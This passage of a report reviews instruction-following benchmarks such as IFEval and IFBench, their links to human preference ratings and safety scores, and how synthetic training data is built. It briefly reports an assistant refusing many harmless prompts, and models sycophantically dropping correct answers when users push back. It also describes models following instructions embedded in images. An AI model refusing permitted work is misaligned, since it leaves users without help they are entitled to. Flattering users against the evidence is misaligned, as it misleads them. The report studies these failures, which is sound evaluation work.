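| Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 | 82.9 and 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro | 77.1 to 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | 75.9 and 73.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3 to 58.6 |

The top score rose by only 0.4 points between May and November, which is about one prompt in 300. The top three models are equally close together. This could be saturation or stagnation, depending on how many of the remaining failures are real model errors. Some probably aren't. For example, the checker for one bullet-point constraint rejects any answer with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, so an answer fails if it has a single word in bold.

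A score of 83% shows that most of the constraints can be met and that the checkers usually accept a correct answer, which the 2025 results had left in doubt. It doesn't show that models can now handle unfamiliar constraints, because Pyatkin and colleagues published the 58 templates and their checkers. Any developer could have generated training prompts from them, and we can't tell from a score whether one did. An answer can also pass without being good, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's "No. 0 1 2 3 4" did.

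Part of the rise also comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, ran seven open models on IFBench with this "thinking" turned off, and the strict prompt-level scores ranged from 28.3% to 51.0%. Qwen3.5 27B scored 44.0%, compared with 76.5% in LLM Stats' *IFBench*, a list of scores from various sources. The list does not state whether thinking was on, but thinking could account for nearly all of the difference. On Xu and colleagues' own benchmark, which reuses IFBench's constraints, turning it on raised this model's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, and the same proportional gain would lift 44.0% to about 74%.

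The LLM Stats figure may be unreliable, because the list ranks Hermes 3 70B, an older open model, first at 81.2%. That looks more like an IFEval score in the wrong column. Xu and colleagues also found that three answers that had passed no longer did after updating to the newest version of IFBench's code. Scores from 2025 and 2026 may therefore come from slightly different checkers.

### Overfitting or difficulty?

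Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the 2025 gap that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints, meaning that developers trained them on those 25 templates or similar ones, and what the models learned does not carry over well to other constraints. There is direct evidence of such training. For example, NVIDIA made synthetic prompts for Nemotron-4 by attaching constraints from IFEval's list to model-written requests.

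But the gap doesn't show how much novelty matters, because some of the new constraints are also harder. Pyatkin and colleagues say they set out to include challenging ones. Keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions requires tracking the whole text, while avoiding commas doesn't. The A-to-Z story is an extreme case. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 12 of the 14 models never managed it in 369 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31.

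The gain from thinking supports the difficulty explanation. Thinking before answering lets a model plan its text and check its draft, but doesn't teach it new templates. If thinking brings large gains, many of the failures without it were probably mistakes in carrying out instructions the model had understood. The constraint groups also ranked similarly in difficulty across all 14 models, with sentence constraints among the three hardest groups for every model. This is weaker evidence because format constraints, the easiest group on average, are also among the closest to IFEval.

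Tülu 3's improvement during training is also hard to explain by overfitting alone. From the SFT checkpoint to the finished model, its IFEval score rose 9.6 points and its IFBench score rose 8.2 points, from 20.7% to 28.9%. IFBench has only 300 prompts, so the gain there is uncertain by several points, but at least some of the improvement seems to have carried over.

The scores by model family suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because more capable models should then do better across the board. Claude Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index in May 2026, but trailed it by about 20 points on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that he thinks precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on other skills such as coding. If he is right, a company's IFBench score would depend largely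 on whether it trained its models to follow such constraints.

Difficulty and narrow training probably both contribute to the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores. Difficulty seems to explain a large part of the gap for strong models, which close much of it by thinking. Narrow training is a better explanation for a small model that scores 80% on IFEval and 21% on IFBench.

A human baseline would help show whether the gap in models' scores comes from one benchmark being harder than the other. If people who had seen neither benchmark did equally well on both, difficulty could not explain the gap. *MMMT-IF* (2024), a test that combines images with several turns of conversation, reports a human baseline in which the people who wrote the reference answers followed 94% of the instructions at each turn. Researchers could also pair each new constraint with an IFEval constraint of similar difficulty,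 or compare models that differ only in which constraints they trained on. The simplest test is to keep IFEval's templates and change only the details, which should make little difference to a model that has learned the general skill.

### The same demand in other words

Dong and colleagues made such changes in IFEval++. They call the altered versions *cousin prompts* and had a language model write three kinds. One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep, and its cousins illustrate all three:

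- **Rephrasing** keeps the task and the constraint but changes the wording. The prompt now asks for "a blog-style article" that "should be at least 400 words long".
- **Distractor addition** adds a demand that does not conflict with the others, here to separate the paragraphs with a single blank line. The checker ignores the addition and tests only the original constraint.
- **Reconfiguration** changes the value of the constraint, for instance to "around 450 words", and the checker's stored settings with it. Some constraints have no value to change, such as an answer in JSON, and in those cases the task changes instead.

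A second language model, with the checkers' source code in its prompt, then looked for cousin prompts whose wording no longer matched their settings. In a trial, it caught 898 of 900 deliberately faulty prompts. The trial was also used to refine the model's instructions, so the true detection rate may be a little lower.

Each of the 541 test cases has ten prompts, the original and nine cousins. The metric *reliable@k* requires a model to pass all of them. For one test case with the answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$:

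$$\text{reliable@}k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if all of } y_1, \dots, y_k \text{ pass}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model's score is the share of test cases with a value of 1. With $k=1$, this is just its ordinary accuracy on IFEval.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5 was the most reliable, but its reliable@10 was about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3% from its IFEval accuracy of 95.9%. The relative drop was 54.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B.

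Most of GPT-5's drop follows from the metric, which requires a model to pass all ten prompts, so such drops alone don't show that models depend on familiar wording. A model that passed each prompt with a probability of 95.9%, independently of the others, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures cluster in certain test cases. Repeating an unchanged prompt has a similar effect, since Qwen2.5 7B's ten random answers to the same prompt often included a failure. Reliable@10 is a useful measure of how often a user can vary a demand without running into a failure. Showing that models have memorised IFEval's phrasing would require a lower pass rate on typical rephrased prompts than on the originals.

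The rankings changed as well. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on IFEval and seventh on reliable@10. Near the top of a saturated benchmark, a few prompts can move a model several places, so this jump may be due more to IFEval's closely spaced scores than to anything unusual in Gemma.

A pilot experiment by Dong and colleagues gives the clearest sign of real inconsistency. They took 48 IFEval prompts that specify a word count and varied both the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and the number. They tested Qwen3-8B on every combination of the three relations and the 76 multiples of ten from 50 to 800, for a total of $3 \times 76 \times 48 = 10{,}944$ prompts.

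The pass rate jumped up and down between neighbouring numbers, most of all with "around". Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many test cases fail. Difficulty can't explain this, since any answer of up to 600 words also satisfies a limit of 610. The model evidently doesn't count its words and stop in time. It may instead produce a text of roughly the right length, which can fall under or over the limit. The experiment covers only one fairly small model, and a model that thinks before answering could well be more consistent.

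The most effective remedy Dong and colleagues found was to generate several answers in parallel and reject the bad ones. This made Qwen3-4B more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B, which had been the most reliable open model in their comparison. Qwen3-4B could evidently follow the instructions, but did not always do so in its first answer.

### More constraints at once

IFEval prompts have at most three constraints, while a company's system prompt may contain a dozen. Anand and Chattaraj tested stacks of 1 to 20 constraints, which they drew at random from the 22 that their checkers covered. For each of seven stack sizes they used 30 stacks and ten requests for advice. The score is the share of single constraints met:

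| Constraints in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 53.5% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 60.4% | 43.3% | 20.0% |

The three models score nearly the same with up to five constraints but diverge sharply beyond that, so a benchmark with IFEval's range would not have shown this difference.

Some of the loss at the bottom of the table is unavoidable, because a stack of 20 constraints contains nearly all of the 15 pairs that no answer can satisfy. Valid JSON alone is incompatible with nine other constraints. In one stack of eight, GPT-5-mini obeyed the JSON constraint and so broke four others, including a title and an all-lowercase rule. A model that ignored JSON could have met those four. The score at 20 constraints therefore partly reflects which of the conflicting constraints a model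 obeys, and a user might well prefer GPT-5-mini's choice if another program has to read the output.

The kind of task matters too. On programming problems, GPT-5-mini came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20 constraints and overtook Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Organising the prompt better recovered some of the loss. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each stack as a checklist grouped by type, with a note on which rule takes priority in a conflict. For stacks of 8 to 20, this raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet's.

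### Constraints spread over a conversation

People often add demands as they go along: first a topic, then a length, then a tone. Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF to test whether models can keep to all of them. They took 54 of IFBench's 58 templates and constructed each task in four steps:

1. A language model stripped a request from an older dataset of its constraints and planned a user's side of a conversation around it, with 4 to 10 turns.
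2. Another step placed one to three constraints in different turns. A program discarded the task if the rewording had altered a number or a quoted phrase.
3. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 played the assistant and then wrote up to eight versions of the final answer.
4. The task stayed in the benchmark only if at least one version met every constraint.

After some rebalancing, 1,245 tasks remained. The tested model receives the prewritten conversation and writes only the last answer, which must satisfy all the constraints from earlier turns.

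Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, 48.4%, and the average over 14 models was 25.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 31.5% of the tasks, even though it had helped to select them. In a subset of 1,168 tasks, all 14 models failed 36%, although GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved each task at least once in eight attempts. As with Dong and colleagues' parallel answers, a model that can meet a constraint may not do so on the first try.

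Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly failed a user's request for a poem in which each sentence begins with the last word of the one before. It ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the checker rejected the poem, though some readers would have accepted it.

The seven open models that Xu and colleagues also ran on IFBench scored about half to two thirds as high on ComplexIF. The constraints are almost the same, so the lower scores must come from something else. On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three, but the share of individual constraints they met stayed between 33% and 40%. Each extra constraint added another chance to fail, as in the calculation with $0.9^3$, without making the others harder, though models did a few points better than independent failures would predict. Anand and Chattaraj did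 see the share of individual constraints met fall, perhaps because they combined many more constraints, with contradictions that Xu and colleagues' selection removed.

Stacking constraints can't be the whole explanation, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 59.3% of the tasks with a single constraint, compared with 77.1% on Artificial Analysis' run of IFBench. The mix of constraints may be responsible. When Xu and colleagues rebalanced their tasks, they removed many with common constraints and kept all those with rare ones. A constraint may have been rare because few attempts at it passed the selection.

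Conversation length made no detectable difference in ComplexIF. Models met as many constraints after ten turns as after four, and broke first-turn constraints no more often than later ones. This seems to contradict an earlier survey, *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), which reports that most models in the MT-Eval benchmark did significantly worse over several turns than in one, and that their errors compounded. The results may differ because the earlier answers in ComplexIF are fixed and come from a strong model, so the model under test never has to build on its own mistakes. Ten turns is also fairly short, and Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark with 50-turn conversations in which accuracy did fall.

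EvolIF, from *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026), simulates a user who keeps changing topics and constraints and gives up after the model has failed too often. The constraints fall into 12 groups. The conversation has no fixed length, and a model can continue after errors if it recovers. GPT-5 performed best, with a stability score of 66.40%, and led Gemini 3 Pro by 5.59%. The gaps between models widened as the conversations went on, so short tests may miss differences that users would notice in long chats.

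### Other languages and images

Multi-IF extends IFEval's English prompts to three turns and translates the resulting conversations into seven more languages, for a total of 4,501 conversations. In Liquid AI's comparisons, every model scored lower on Multi-IF than on IFEval. Gemma 4 E4B dropped by 10 points and Granite 4.0-1B by 36, although the two are only eight points apart on IFEval. These totals don't separate the effect of the extra turns from that of the added languages.

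Some constraints depend on the language, so translation alone is not enough to make a fair test. For example, a rule about capital letters can't apply to Japanese, which has none. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz et al., 2025) therefore combines general constraints with ones specific to French, Japanese and Spanish. Performance across the eight models tested varied widely between languages and between types of instruction, so an English score is weak evidence of performance in other languages.

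*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that can also process images, does something similar for Chinese and English. Its 1,279 test prompts have three constraints each on average, drawn from 52 types. Each type is labeled with the languages it suits, and the checkers have separate rules for each language. To measure length, for example, they count words between spaces in English but characters in Chinese, which does not put spaces between words. Qwen3-VL-8B scored almost the same in both languages, 79.0% in Chinese and 78.6% in English. If the checkers had been made for English, any difference between the two scores might have come from the checkers rather than the model.

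Images also introduce a new kind of failure. In part of the benchmark, the picture shows a written task, such as classifying a restaurant review as positive or negative, and the user asks only for a transcript of the text. Models often carried out the task instead, as when Qwen3-VL-8B answered "Negative". Xiao and colleagues call this *visual instruction hijacking*. Their checker passes an answer if fewer than about one in ten characters would have to change to match the text in the image. Adding these prompts lowered the score of MiMo-VL-7B from 71.4% to 64.7% but hardly affected Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

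Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,547 prompts from the same pipeline, which they kept separate from the test prompts. Its score rose by 10.6 points to 89.3% on their benchmark, by 2.8 points on IFEval, and by 3.1 points on MM-IFEval, an older benchmark with images. InternVL3.5-8B gained 22.9 points on the new benchmark, 6.3 on IFEval and 3.0 on MM-IFEval. Both models improved by far the most on the new benchmark, whose prompts resembled their training data.

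## How closely do the scores track broader measures of alignment?

Among models that differ widely in size and age, those with higher IFEval scores usually get higher ratings from human users. The relationship is much weaker among versions of a single model, and in one experiment it nearly reversed. There is little evidence that IFEval scores reliably track safety or honesty.

### What the broader tests measure and cost

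Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so visitors can't judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. The votes give each model a rating $R$, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

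$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use an LLM judge in place of the visitors. The judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the share of wins. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions from five datasets and Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems, according to *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025). AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled score, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

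FollowBench is closer to IFEval because it also attaches constraints to requests and makes them harder level by level. Its constraints concern content, situation, style, format and examples. A short program can't check many of these, so an LLM judge decides whether an answer meets them. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) used GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, as the judge.

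*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) puts the judge's fees at about $10 per tested model for AlpacaEval, $20 for Arena-Hard and nothing for IFEval. The paper's simpler GPT-4o judge graded Arena-Hard's prompts for $2 and matched human rankings about as well as the original, so IFEval's saving can be smaller. Even at $2 per model, the fees add up for a developer who tests hundreds of checkpoints.

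Chatbot Arena relies on volunteers, and its main drawback is the time it takes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Arena*, noted that it is hard to collect enough votes for new models quickly. For their main experiment, they chose only models with more than 10,000 votes each.

### A comparison of 23 models

Liu and colleagues compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 23 models, as it stood in April 2025. They used *Spearman's correlation*, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on two lists of $n$ models, then

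$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. When ranks are tied, the formula gives a close approximation.

The Arena publishes its ranking with and without *style control*, a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of the answers. Liu and colleagues used the style-controlled ranking for their main results and reported the other in an appendix:

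| Benchmark | Correlation, style-controlled ranking | Correlation, ranking without style control |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| IFEval, strict | 0.880 | 0.895 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.727 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.815 |

MixEval consists of multiple-choice and short-answer questions from existing benchmarks, selected to resemble real users' queries.

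IFEval's lead over Arena-Hard in the first column is too small to matter. With 23 models, a single model five or six places out of order lowers the correlation by about 0.015, roughly the size of the lead. Without style control, Arena-Hard is ahead. IFEval therefore seems to have ranked these models about as well as Arena-Hard did, without judge fees. Its lead over AlpacaEval is larger but also shrinks without style control.

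IFEval combined with a judged benchmark tracked the style-controlled ranking more closely than either did alone. When Liu and colleagues averaged each model's ranks on loose IFEval and Arena-Hard, the correlation with that ranking rose to 0.946. When they used length-controlled AlpacaEval instead of Arena-Hard, it rose from 0.746 to 0.925. The checkers may catch failures that the judges miss, but averaging two noisy rankings also removes some noise, whatever they measure.

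A test of word limits and bullet points predicts which model people prefer, possibly because larger and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so many unrelated tests put them in a similar order. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found an even higher correlation with Arena ratings, about 0.97, for a version of HotpotQA, even though HotpotQA tests whether a model can combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, not whether people like its answers. That figure is partly luck, because HotpotQA was the best match among many tasks.

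General skill doesn't make every benchmark correlate strongly with the Arena. On nine models, Zhao and colleagues found correlations with the Arena of 0.56 for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 0.37 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An average of six standard benchmarks had a slightly negative correlation. IFEval, at 0.919, therefore tracks the Arena more closely than an arbitrary benchmark would, although nine models are a small sample and they all came from the Arena's top 30.

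### The ten best models

The correlation is much lower among the ten models that the Arena ranked highest. Liu and colleagues' published scores put them in this order, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks:

| Model | Arena rank among the ten | IFEval score | IFEval rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 91.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2 | 90.7 | 3 | 1 |
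| GPT-4o | 3 | 87.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 87.2 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 89.3 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 92.2 | 1 | 30.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.5 | 84.3 | 9 | 6.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 83.8 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 89.3 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10 | 87.3 | 7 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 97, so $\rho = 1 - 6 \times 97 / 990$, or about 0.41. Nearly a third of the total comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which has the best IFEval score but is tied for sixth in the Arena.

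Statisticians call this effect *restriction of range*. The correlation between two measures depends on how much the cases being compared differ, as well as on how closely the measures are related. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. The 23 models span 36 points on IFEval, from 56.5 to 92.2, while the top ten span only eight. The standard error of a score near 88% on 541 prompts is about 1.4 points, so chance alone could swap the order of several neighbouring models in the table. The 13 models below the top ten span 31 points, and the correlation among them is 0.87.

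The judged benchmarks did no better among the same ten top models. Their correlations with the Arena were 0.34 for Arena-Hard and 0.16 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. These figures are very uncertain because there are so few models. For example, an observed correlation of 0.41 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

These models are all old now, and the range of scores has narrowed further. Among models that score around 95% on IFEval, a lead of a point or two is probably almost useless for predicting which one people would prefer.

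### Is Chatbot Arena a good yardstick?

A high correlation with the Arena is only as informative as the Arena itself. Zhao and colleagues objected in 2024 that most of its prompts were in English, most conversations were simple and single-turn, and open participation could make vote quality uneven. *From Benchmarks to Skills* argues that voters reward fluency, brevity and apparent confidence over factual precision, and tend to mark down cautious answers. The Arena's operators also control which models are compared, and they change the odds of each pairing as models are added or removed.

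Two figures from a smaller arena support Zhao and colleagues' complaints. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, collected 1,685 votes in four days at a conference and online. They discarded 394 of them (23%), mostly because the voter could not have had time to read both answers or the votes looked like noise. Only 86 of the remaining 1,291 battles went beyond the first question.

The claim about brevity has less support. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Lists and bold text also helped answers win. If Chatbot Arena's voters have similar preferences, its ratings without style control are higher for models that write long answers, which can exceed a word limit.

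Style control is meant to remove that credit. It adds a term to the model of the votes:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_A - R_B) + \gamma^{\mathsf T} z\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $z$ describes how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headers, list items and bold passages, and $\gamma$ is the estimated influence of each difference on the vote. The ratings then reflect the part of the votes that style does not explain. In Huang and colleagues' first arena, the adjustment narrowed the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 to 208 points.

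Liu and colleagues concede that Chatbot Arena is not a gold standard, because its data collection is opaque and may be biased. They used it because they had no better alternative and other researchers use it, and they chose the style-controlled ranking to reduce the bias. This is reasonable, but style control corrects only for length and formatting, not for careless votes or voters who cannot tell a confident error from a correct answer. The 0.919 is best read as agreement with the most widely used record of human preference, whose accuracy is unknown.

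### Versions of one model

A developer choosing between two training recipes faces a different question, because both recipes start from the same base model and the resulting models don't differ in size or age as the 23 models do.

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested this situation with LLaMA-7B, a base model that is now very old. They fine-tuned it on subsets of four public datasets, chosen either at random or by published selection methods, such as taking the examples with the longest answers or the highest ratings from another model. With 1,000 training examples, IFEval accuracy and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate were very weakly correlated. With larger subsets the correlation was close to negative, so the recipes that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on the other.

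Diddee and Ippolito ran AlpacaEval on only 300 of its 805 prompts to save money. The smaller sample adds noise, which would weaken any correlation but would not by itself turn a positive one negative.

Their result is compatible with the 0.919. Suppose that a model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of its general skill $g$ and a part specific to that benchmark, $u_1$ or $u_2$. If $g$ is unrelated to the specific parts, and these have the same variance, the ordinary correlation between the two scores is

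$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g) + \operatorname{Cov}(u_1,u_2)}{\operatorname{Var}(g) + \operatorname{Var}(u)}$$

Suppose the specific parts each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.5, so gains on one benchmark tend to come with losses on the other. Among models whose general skill varies widely, with a variance of 9, the correlation is $(9 - 0.5)/(9 + 1) = 0.85$. Among versions with the same general skill, the variance of $g$ is zero and the correlation is −0.5. The trade-off is the same in both cases, but differences in general skill hide it in the first.

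Diddee and Ippolito's models fit the second case. A dozen versions trained on 1,000 examples all scored between 34% and 36% on MMLU, so they hardly differed in general knowledge. They did differ in training data, which can easily make the two scores diverge. For example, training on long, detailed answers might teach a model to write the kind of text a judge rates highly but give it no practice in stopping at 100 words.

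Two studies also found that, for the same base model, a change in training can affect constraint satisfaction differently from other abilities. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on carefully selected subsets improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but in all four settings the model trained on the full dataset did best on IFEval. The paper's explanation is that following instructions depends more on how much the data covers than on the quality of each example. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) added adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to three base models and trained them on instruction data. Numerical reasoning improved considerably, but strict scores on IFEval and IFBench did not improve.

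### Ten assistants from one base model

Huang and colleagues' study is the most useful recent one, because it includes votes from people. They gave ten AI agents the same 30-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA and six days to turn it into an assistant. The agents chose their own data and training methods. Huang and colleagues then ran the ten finished models on 20 benchmarks and in their arena. The published scores give the following rank correlations with IFBench, where a positive value means that models with higher IFBench scores also did better, or were safer, on the other measure:

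| Measure | Rank correlation with IFBench |
|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, LLM judge | 0.73 |
| WildBench v2, LLM judge | 0.68 |
| Human rating, without style control | 0.57 |
| Human rating, with style control | 0.38 |
| StrongREJECT, refusing to help with harmful requests | 0.43 |
| MASK, honesty under pressure to lie | 0.02 |
| FORTRESS, low risk on adversarial prompts | −0.17 |

With only ten models, a correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so only the two judged benchmarks correlate clearly with IFBench. WildBench, in which a judge rates answers to real users' questions, tracked the human ratings without style control far more closely, with a correlation of 0.95.

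The ten IFBench scores lay between 21.3% and 27.7%, and on 300 prompts each has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The range is again restricted, so the true correlation with human ratings could well be stronger than 0.38.

In a second stage, each agent received the votes from its own model's battles and had three more days for training. The correlation between IFBench and the style-controlled rating was then 0.49, but leaving out one assistant, trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, raises it to 0.90. That assistant came second among the agents' models in the human ratings and last on IFBench.

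The changes between the two stages are more relevant to a developer, because each assistant is compared with its own earlier version. Huang and colleagues measured improvement in the arena relative to NVIDIA's own assistant, which took part in both rounds. They found no detectable relationship between this improvement and the change in IFBench score (correlation −0.17). The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 points with voters, while its IFBench score rose only from 24.3% to 26.0%. Its typical answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508. GPT-6 Astra's assistant had one of the largest gains on IFBench, from 27.7% to 31.3%, but its standing with voters hardly changed.

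These results suggest that a positive correlation can appear even among versions of one model if some are better trained than others. Comparing each version with its predecessor removes most of that advantage, and what remains is close to noise. Ten models are too few to be conclusive, but nothing in the study supports using a gain of a few points on IFBench as a sign that users will prefer the new version.

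### Safety and honesty

Liu and colleagues use "alignment" to mean following instructions and giving helpful, high-quality answers, so their correlations are no evidence about safety. Lambert and colleagues did measure safety, and in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 it fell during training while IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 scores rose. The two larger versions allow a check on whether this was a peculiarity of the small one. The table lists the change in points at each stage:

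| Model and stage | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, DPO | +8.3 | +21.1 | −5.9 |
| 8B, RLVR | +1.3 | +1.0 | −1.7 |
| 70B, DPO | +0.5 | +23.3 | −5.4 |
| 70B, RLVR | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| 405B, DPO | +2.6 | +19.4 | −2.2 |
| 405B, RLVR | +1.0 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

DPO accounted for most of the loss in safety at every model size. It also produced nearly all of the gain in AlpacaEval, about 20 points at each size, while its gains in IFEval ranged from almost nothing to eight points. Safety fell almost as much in the 70B model, where IFEval barely changed, as in the 8B model. The decline therefore seems to accompany preference training, and there is little reason to attribute it to better constraint following.

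About 15% of the prompts collected for DPO concerned safety or requests a model should decline, so a lack of safety data is not an obvious explanation either. The RLVR stage changed all three scores only slightly. Pyatkin and colleagues found that much longer training against the checkers alone can lower AlpacaEval scores.

Huang and colleagues' ten assistants differ far more in safety than in constraint satisfaction. The assistants trained by the agents Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 21.7% on IFBench. On StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests (lower is safer), Kimi's assistant scored 1.0 and Gemini's scored 43.6. The agents' instructions did not mention safety, so evidently only some agents trained for it or picked data that taught it.

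In the second stage, voters liked MiniMax's assistant better, but its IFBench score fell from 25.0% to 16.3% and its StrongREJECT score worsened from 2.6 to 24.5. Its honesty score on MASK rose from 63.0 to 79.3, though this may not be a real gain in honesty. The untrained base model had the highest MASK score, 83.6, because it rarely gave a coherent answer, and the new version of MiniMax's assistant had also started leaving out required parts of its answers on other benchmarks.

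Safety scores can also mislead, because a model that refused every request would look perfectly safe on a test with only harmful ones. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview had the lowest risk of the ten on FORTRESS in the first stage, but it also refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's assistant.

IFEval can't detect such problems because its checkers test only whether a response meets the stated constraints, not whether the model should have followed the instruction. Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour in exactly three paragraphs. A model that writes the letter passes, and a model that declines in one sentence fails. If the constraints were "no commas" and "at most 100 words", the refusal "I can't help with that." would also pass. Because IFEval's prompts are mostly harmless, this rarely affects the published scores, but the scores also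 contain almost no information about how a model handles harmful requests.

False answers can also pass, such as one that names the wrong builder of the first artificial ice rink. A model could give in every time a user questions a correct answer and still keep to every word limit, so *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users against the evidence, needs its own tests. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) runs one alongside IFEval, in which the user replies "Are you sure?" to see whether the model abandons a correct answer.

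Preference scores don't fill this gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that preference training can increase sycophancy when the data favors answers that agree with the user. It recommends varying the user's stated opinion and scoring agreement separately from correctness. Such a test can distinguish a model that agrees because the user is right from one that would have agreed anyway.

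## How are the checkers used to make and grade synthetic training data?

IFEval has no training set, so developers who want to fine-tune a model for it have to make their own examples, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) did for base models in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. It is easy to fill a constraint template with new values, attach it to a request and run the public checker on the answer. It is harder to make the prompts varied and to get answers that meet their constraints.

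### Tülu 3's persona prompts

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues wrote 33 example instructions, one or two for each of IFEval's 25 templates. They then had GPT-4o write new instructions, giving it one example and one persona at a time and asking it to write from that persona's point of view. GPT-4o answered the new instructions in a separate prompt, which produced 29,980 instruction-answer pairs for SFT. Lambert and colleagues mention no checker at this stage, and GPT-4o itself fails some IFEval prompts, so some of the answers probably break the constraints they were meant to teach.

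The data still had a large effect. When Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model without any persona data, its IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while its AlpacaEval 2 and safety scores each rose by about a point. This experiment also removed synthetic math and coding problems, but those would do little to teach a model to follow constraints such as avoiding commas, so the constraint data probably accounts for nearly all of the 19-point drop.

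Lambert and colleagues screened their training data for copies of test prompts. They counted a test prompt as copied if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training example. This detects repeated text, but not a new request with the same kind of constraint, such as a word limit. The SFT model's score of 72.8 therefore measures how well it handles new prompts with kinds of constraints it saw in training.

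GPT-4o wrote the worse answer in each DPO pair by loosening one constraint in a persona prompt and answering the rewritten prompt, so that the answer broke the original constraint. This method produced nearly 20,000 pairs and clearly improved IFEval scores.

For other pairs, Lambert and colleagues added IFEval's constraints to existing requests, collected answers from four models, and had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They then ran the checkers on the preferred answers in more than 66,000 such pairs, and only about 26,000 (roughly 40%) passed. This is further evidence that preferred answers often break their constraints.

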